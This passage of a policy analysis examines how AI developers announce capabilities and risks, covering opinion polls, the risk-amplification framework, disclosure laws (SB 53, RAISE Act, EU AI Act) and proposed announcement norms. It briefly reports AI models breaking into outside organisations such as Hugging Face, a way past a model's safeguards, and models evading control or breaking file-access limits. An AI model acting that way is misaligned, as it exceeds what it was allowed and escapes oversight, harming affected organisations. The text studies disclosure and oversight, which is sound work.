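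Altman's promise made things worse. When a company tells people to expect an expert in everything and then delivers only a solid improvement, they learn to discount what it says next, which may include a warning. Exaggerating what one model can do can therefore lead people to underestimate the danger of later ones.

Eight months after the launch, Bessent and Powell were warning banks about Mythos. A month later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-held belief about one of Erdős's problems. People who concluded in August 2025 that progress had stalled were wrong about capability, though that doesn't settle how dangerous the newer models are.

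It is much less clear that the disappointment changed policy. Washington had already lost interest in strict AI rules before GPT-5 appeared. The launch gave existing opponents of regulation a new argument. By June 2026 Sacks was defending the government's decision to restrict a model as too dangerous.

### What the polls asked

Polls reported in 2026 show that Americans were uneasy about AI, but the questions measured quite different things.

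| Pollster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | Half said more concerned. |
| Gallup, of Generation Z | Do you feel excited about AI? | 22% said yes. |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Is it "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate"? | 64% said no. |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Are you worried about higher electricity rates? | 77% said yes. |
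| Gallup and Economist/YouGov | Do you oppose a data centre in your area? | At least 71% said yes in both polls. |

Axios reported the first two results and Lichtenberg the rest. Apart from the quoted words, the table paraphrases the questions. The Reuters/Ipsos question about data centres combines whether to build them with how fast, so someone who would happily see them built slowly could also say no. Pew's question compares two feelings without measuring how strong either is, so a mildly worried person who isn't excited about AI gives the same answer as someone who is terrified.

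None of these questions measures whether people trust the companies that develop AI. Half the country could be concerned because they believe the developers' warnings or because they think the developers are lying, and Pew's result would be the same. The data centre polls may have more to do with electricity bills than with AI. To learn whether past warnings have damaged developers' credibility, a pollster would have to ask separately whether people think the companies are competent and whether they think they are honest, and repeat both questions after each major warning.

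### Amplified compared with what?

When the framework appeared in 1988, the anthropologist Steve Rayner objected to the word "amplification" because it suggests that a risk has a true size which people then exaggerate. An engineer can compare an amplifier's input with its output, but no one has a neutral instrument for measuring risk. Even experts' estimates depend on choices about which harms to count and how to count them.

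The objection is especially serious for AI, because informed people's estimates of the chance of extinction run from almost zero to well over 10%. Saying that the public "amplified" Coxon's warning may imply that he was wrong, and calling the reaction to GPT-5 "attenuation" can imply that the danger was real.

Kasperson and colleagues reply that the framework doesn't need a true risk to measure against. You can compare what each person or institution received with what they passed on. Amazon's researchers reported a way past one model's safeguards, and a day after Jassy described it to Bessent, the government was calling it a national security threat. The signal grew as it was passed on, whether or not the officials were right. Coxon's message, by contrast, changed very little as it spread. It reached far more people than earlier versions had, and most of them could read his own words.

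This reply works for tracing a message, but judging whether the reaction was excessive requires at least a rough estimate of the danger. Later events sometimes settle part of the question, as they did for the claim that AI progress had stalled in 2025. Nobody can check Coxon's warning that way yet.

The framework is also much better at explaining a reaction afterwards than at predicting it. If Sharma's resignation had drawn 142 million views, his seniority, his work on safeguards and the turn against data centres would have seemed like good explanations. Researchers could test the framework properly by scoring new warnings for drama, imagery and agreement among insiders as they appear, then checking whether the scores predicted how far each warning spread.

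## What the evidence means for rules and norms on announcements

The law covers an AI developer's announcements only when they discuss extreme danger, help sell shares or products, or report serious incidents. Companies mostly decide for themselves how to describe test conditions, failures and doubt, so the evidence on trust and reassurance applies mainly to voluntary norms.

### What the law already requires

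| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a public report with each new frontier model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
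| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Prompt reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | The higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| US securities and consumer law | In force | No misleading statements to investors or customers | Depends on the case |

SB 53 comes closest to regulating announcements directly. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) bars a developer from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about catastrophic risks from its frontier models or how it manages them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human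 oversight, or a model evading control.

A company could break this rule by exaggerating a danger as well as by playing one down. It doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely reassures the public without a reasonable basis could still break the law.

SB 53's rule would miss some of the industry's past misstatements. Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems made no claim about danger, so the law wouldn't cover it. OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face, which described its test environment as "highly isolated", is a harder case. California would have to show that the phrase concerned a risk on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, that it was materially misleading, and that the good-faith exception didn't apply.

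The penalties are also small. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, when they also added the good-faith exception. Anthropic's share sale raised 81,000 times the current maximum. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the fine. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not cover a developer that reached the frontier with less. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definition of which models the law covers.

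Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. They can do this in a system card. But a company that involved no outsiders can still comply by saying so.

New York copied the ban and its exception almost word for word in the State Senate's *S. 8828*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. Members of the public can't sue under the Act. It became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026), but the version in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) doesn't take effect until January. Both state laws face federal opposition. Morrison Foerster's *New York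 Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override both laws.

Older laws cover routine claims. Federal securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. That includes half-truths, such as boasting that a model passed one test while hiding that it failed a harder version. Silence alone generally isn't a violation unless another rule requires the company to speak. Anthropic now has public shareholders who could sue over a misleading claim.

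The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on deceiving consumers, expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. This standard is close to defining an overstatement as a claim that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. Customers can't sue under the federal ban, but Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026) reports that New York's consumer law allows private lawsuits over deceptive practices.

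### Models that never go on sale in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but does not require them to tell the public. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under the code, they must report how they have used each model, including to develop other models.

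These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Office can now demand documents, examine models and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews, the Office sent requests to both companies about their models' attacks on outside organisations because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

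They disagree because the Act applies to general-purpose models that a company has "placed on the market". Its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, a developer could test a dangerous prototype and lose control of it without having to report this to the AI Office, as long as it never sold the prototype. OpenAI says that an internal research model of this kind carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

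*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal models and sets out a way that it could. One of the Act's explanatory notes treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that gives its staff a coding assistant based on an unreleased model has arguably done this. But the same note exempts models used for purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

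If Pistillo's interpretation is right, the Act would probably cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding. A company would still have a good case that the research exemption covers a prototype its researchers are only testing. It could therefore have to report on a model its staff use every day but not on a less familiar and possibly more dangerous one that it is still testing.

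Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside it. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. If the prototype had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

Developers sometimes report incidents that they may not have to, as Hennis (2026) describes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI sent no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems", and that the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. A regulator that relies on voluntary reports will learn mostly about incidents that companies are willing to discuss.

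The gap matters because companies use their best models internally first. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR that internal models are about two months ahead of public ones on average. The simplest fix would be to base the reporting duty on what the model did, so that a developer would have to report any model that got into someone else's computers, whether or not it had sold the model.

California's law covers internal use. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. But the public can't see these summaries. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Two of the four kinds require death or injury, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this seriously increases catastrophic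 risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

### What companies have promised to publish

Companies have also made their own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted the strongest commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so policies could evidently be much better.

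The 12 companies scored between 0% and 77% on their promises to share test results. Anthropic scored highest, and OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. But all 12 scored 0% on promising to let outside testers write their reports independently and without suppression.

Some promises also weakened without explanation. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August that commitment was gone and much of the policy had changed from "would" to "may". Anthropic dropped a promise to pause unilaterally, but published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, not what they did. Some companies may do better than their policies require, but outsiders can check little in a promise that says "may" or "as appropriate".

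*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) covers large companies in general, not only AI developers. The researchers searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any mention of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000 (95% CI 54% to 70%). Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed when the researchers chose it, so these percentages probably don't describe the companies that warn most about AI.

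Saeri and colleagues conclude that companies which disclose AI risks gain little credit for it and may attract criticism, because disclosure isn't yet normal. That is plausible, but they inferred it rather than measuring how investors or the public reacted. The experiments on trust had mixed results. Openness about vaccines' faults raised trust in health authorities, while student nurses punished silence about risks more than they rewarded openness. If developers do get little credit for disclosing risks, a voluntary norm will be hard to sustain, because each company will be tempted to wait for the others to disclose first.

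### Seven norms for an announcement

A developer should describe what its model can do separately from the harm it might cause. Most of the evidence for this comes from past announcements, such as that of Mythos, where outside tests supported the capability claim more than the danger claim. No experiment described so far compares announcements that separate the two claims with announcements that mix them, so this norm rests on judgement. Journalists may well mix the claims again, since "AI can hack banks" makes a better headline than a result from a test network, but readers could then compare the headline with what the developer wrote.

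**Announcements should state the test conditions and the failures.** Readers can't interpret a score unless they know how many tries the model had, whether its safeguards were on and what it failed to do. The experiments on openness about vaccines' faults give moderately good support for disclosing failures. The case for stating test conditions rests on examples such as the Firefox exploits, where Anthropic mentioned the missing sandbox only in a footnote. Too much detail can bury the main point or worry people needlessly, as the study of carbon dioxide monitoring suggests. A developer can list beside the score the conditions that would change how readers interpret it, and leave the rest to the system card.

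**Developers should give a range and say what would change it.** This norm has the strongest experimental support, since ranges reduce trust in speakers only slightly at first and may protect it when bad news follows. The experiments were about vaccines and official statistics, so their results apply best to measured capabilities. For the chance of a catastrophe, where the usual objection is that nobody can calculate a range, a developer could publish the spread of its staff's estimates, label them as opinions, and name a test result that would raise or lower them.

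**Companies should promise a date for their next update.** OpenAI promised its report on the Hugging Face attack "in the coming weeks", so nobody could tell whether it was late. WHO advises officials to warn people that early information may change, though the experiments didn't test whether giving a date helps. A deadline can lead a company to publish weak conclusions, and Anthropic blamed its overconfident explanation in July partly on its wish to disclose quickly. The company should therefore promise to report what it knows by that date, even if it still doesn't know the cause.

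**Developers should reassure the public only with evidence.** The findings on this norm are mixed. Vague reassurance lowered trust in the vaccine experiments, and the British assurances about beef ended badly, but the bare safety statement in the Australian experiment did no obvious harm. Presenting evidence doesn't reliably calm people either. The better reason for the norm is that unsupported reassurance misinforms people who must decide what to do, including the developer's own safety staff.

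**Companies should correct an error as prominently as they made the original claim.** Weil deleted his post, but the deletion didn't reach everyone who had already read it. This norm is based more on judgement than on experiments, because the experiments on corrections showed every participant the correction and so didn't test whether prominence helps it reach people. Prominent corrections of trivial errors could distract readers from the important ones, and any correction repeats the false claim to some extent. A sensible rule would require companies to correct errors that could have changed an ordinary reader's view of what a model can do or how dangerous it is. They would publish the correction through the same channel and leave the original visible with a note. The state laws in California and New York are looser, since a developer that learns more after reporting an incident "may" amend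 its report but doesn't have to.

**An outside tester should confirm an announcement's main claim.** Outside review has already made the public better informed. The UK's testers found limits to Mythos as well as strengths, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident while gathering records for METR. None of the experiments tested whether such confirmation makes people trust an AI company more. The most serious objection is that a developer can choose a friendly tester, or withdraw access from one that criticises it. The tester should therefore be free to publish without the company's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. None of the 12 developers had promised this.

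The evidence is strongest for reporting ranges, but outside testing would probably prevent more misstatements. A developer can report a precise range for a badly chosen test, and only someone with access to the model is likely to notice.

### Security, competition, lawsuits and ritual

Developers can reasonably object that some of this information would help attackers. SB 53 lets a company remove details from the documents it requires to protect public safety, national security, the company's own cybersecurity or its trade secrets, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is a good solution, and developers could follow the same rule in announcements. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that companies in general can admit their AI systems have security weaknesses without describing their defences.

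This doesn't work when even revealing that a finding exists would be dangerous, as with the flaws in cryptography. The company should then tell an independent expert when it expects to disclose the finding, and the expert should be free to object publicly if the company doesn't disclose it by then.

Disclosure may show rivals what is possible, but developers already publish their best scores to attract customers, so they can't easily claim that their worst ones are trade secrets. The harder competitive problem is that a candid company may lose customers to a quieter one. If only one developer admits that its model breaks its limits in 3 of every 1,000 sessions, customers will see its number and none from its rivals. If every developer has to publish the number, customers can choose the safest model, and candour will lose a developer much less business. This is a good reason to make the most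 important disclosures compulsory.

The legal objection is that candour exposes companies to lawsuits. In the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader argues that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to avoid the subject. This could well happen in interviews and blog posts, where companies don't have to discuss it. The law reduces this risk by requiring a risk summary with each new frontier model and by excusing reasonable mistakes. But a cautious lawyer might still tell an executive not to give a personal estimate of the danger, and these estimates are among the most useful things outsiders hear.

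*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough records of safety work reduce a careful company's legal risk. It cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that such records can help the operators of nuclear plants. It also describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI company therefore can't count on defending its failure to run a test by showing that no other company runs it.

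Their argument is stronger for keeping records than for publishing them. A company could document everything, show it to a court if necessary and tell the public nothing. Records also protect a company only if it acted on them, because a file showing that staff noticed a danger and carried on would help the people suing.

Finally, companies can meet disclosure rules with long documents that contain little useful information. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some measures against AI risks but rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. They also describe the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme. Reviewers found the 24 organisations' reports general and hard to compare or verify.

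Compulsory reporting has worked better elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to disclose emissions in their annual reports. But people can measure and compare emissions, unlike statements such as "we take a layered approach to safety". AI rules are more likely to work if they require every developer to report the same few numbers, such as how many incidents it found and how long each went unnoticed. Companies might then search less carefully to keep the incident count low, so they should also report how many records they searched.

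### Rewriting an announcement

Suppose a developer announces an invented model called Larch:

> Larch does the work of a senior software engineer, solving nine out of ten real-world problems. Our rigorous testing confirms that Larch is safe and never acts outside its instructions. We take safety extremely seriously and will share more soon.

The company's records contain four results:

- Larch attempted to fix 200 bugs that would each take a skilled engineer less than two hours. It fixed 180 within five tries, but only 124 on the first.
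- It completed 6 of 40 jobs that would take an engineer a day or more.
- In 100 simulated work sessions, it never opened a file that testers had told it to leave alone.
- An outside tester repeated the 200 bug fixes, and Larch succeeded on the first try in 118.

The announcement overstates the model's capability, because the company tested it on bugs and small projects, not on an engineer's whole job. The reassurance also goes beyond the evidence, because even if Larch opened a forbidden file in 3% of sessions, it would have about a 5% chance of committing no violations in 100 sessions (0.97¹⁰⁰). At that rate, a million sessions would include about 30,000 violations.

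The company could write this instead:

> On its first try, Larch fixed 124 of 200 software bugs that would each take a skilled engineer less than two hours (62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 68%). It completed only 6 of 40 jobs that would take a day or more (15%, interval 7% to 29%). An outside tester repeated the shorter tasks and published a result of 59%. In 100 simulated work sessions, Larch never opened a file we had told it not to open. That is too few sessions to rule out a rate as high as 3 in 100, and we haven't tested Larch on a real company's network. Until we know more, we recommend giving it access only to the files it needs. By 1 March we will publish the results of 10,000 more sessions. If Larch breaks the rule in more than 10 of them, we will stop it from opening any file without a person's approval.

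| Change | Reason | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of task replace "a senior software engineer". | The company didn't test the whole job. | Judgement |
| "Nine out of ten" becomes 62%. | Larch needed up to five tries to reach 90%, and many users will expect it to work the first time. | Judgement |
| The announcement includes the failures on long jobs. | Customers need to know which work not to give it. | Partly experiments on openness about vaccines |
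| Each score has a range. | Later tests will probably give somewhat different results. | Experiments on vaccines and official statistics |
| An outside tester's result appears beside the company's. | The company profits from a high score. | Judgement |
| Safety has its own paragraph. | Skill at fixing bugs doesn't show that Larch obeys its limits. | Judgement |
| A test result and its limits replace "safe" and "never". | 100 sessions can't support either word. | Partly experiments on vague reassurance about vaccines |
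| Customers get advice about files. | They can reduce the risk themselves. | Experiments on mobile-phone radiation |
| "Soon" becomes a date. | Readers can check whether the company kept its promise. | Judgement |
| The company says which result would make it act. | Readers know in advance what a bad result would mean. | Partly one trial with heart patients |

None of these experiments tested an AI developer describing its own product, and readers may be more suspicious of a company than of a health official. Researchers could show each of the two announcements to a different group and ask how often readers expect Larch to succeed, how safe they think it is and whether they trust the company. They could then tell half of each group that the 10,000 new sessions contained 40 violations.

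The new version is also much longer and less exciting, so many people will see only a headline. The company could suggest the headline "Larch fixes most short bugs on the first try but fails at most longer jobs", which a journalist could copy without overstating what the model can do.
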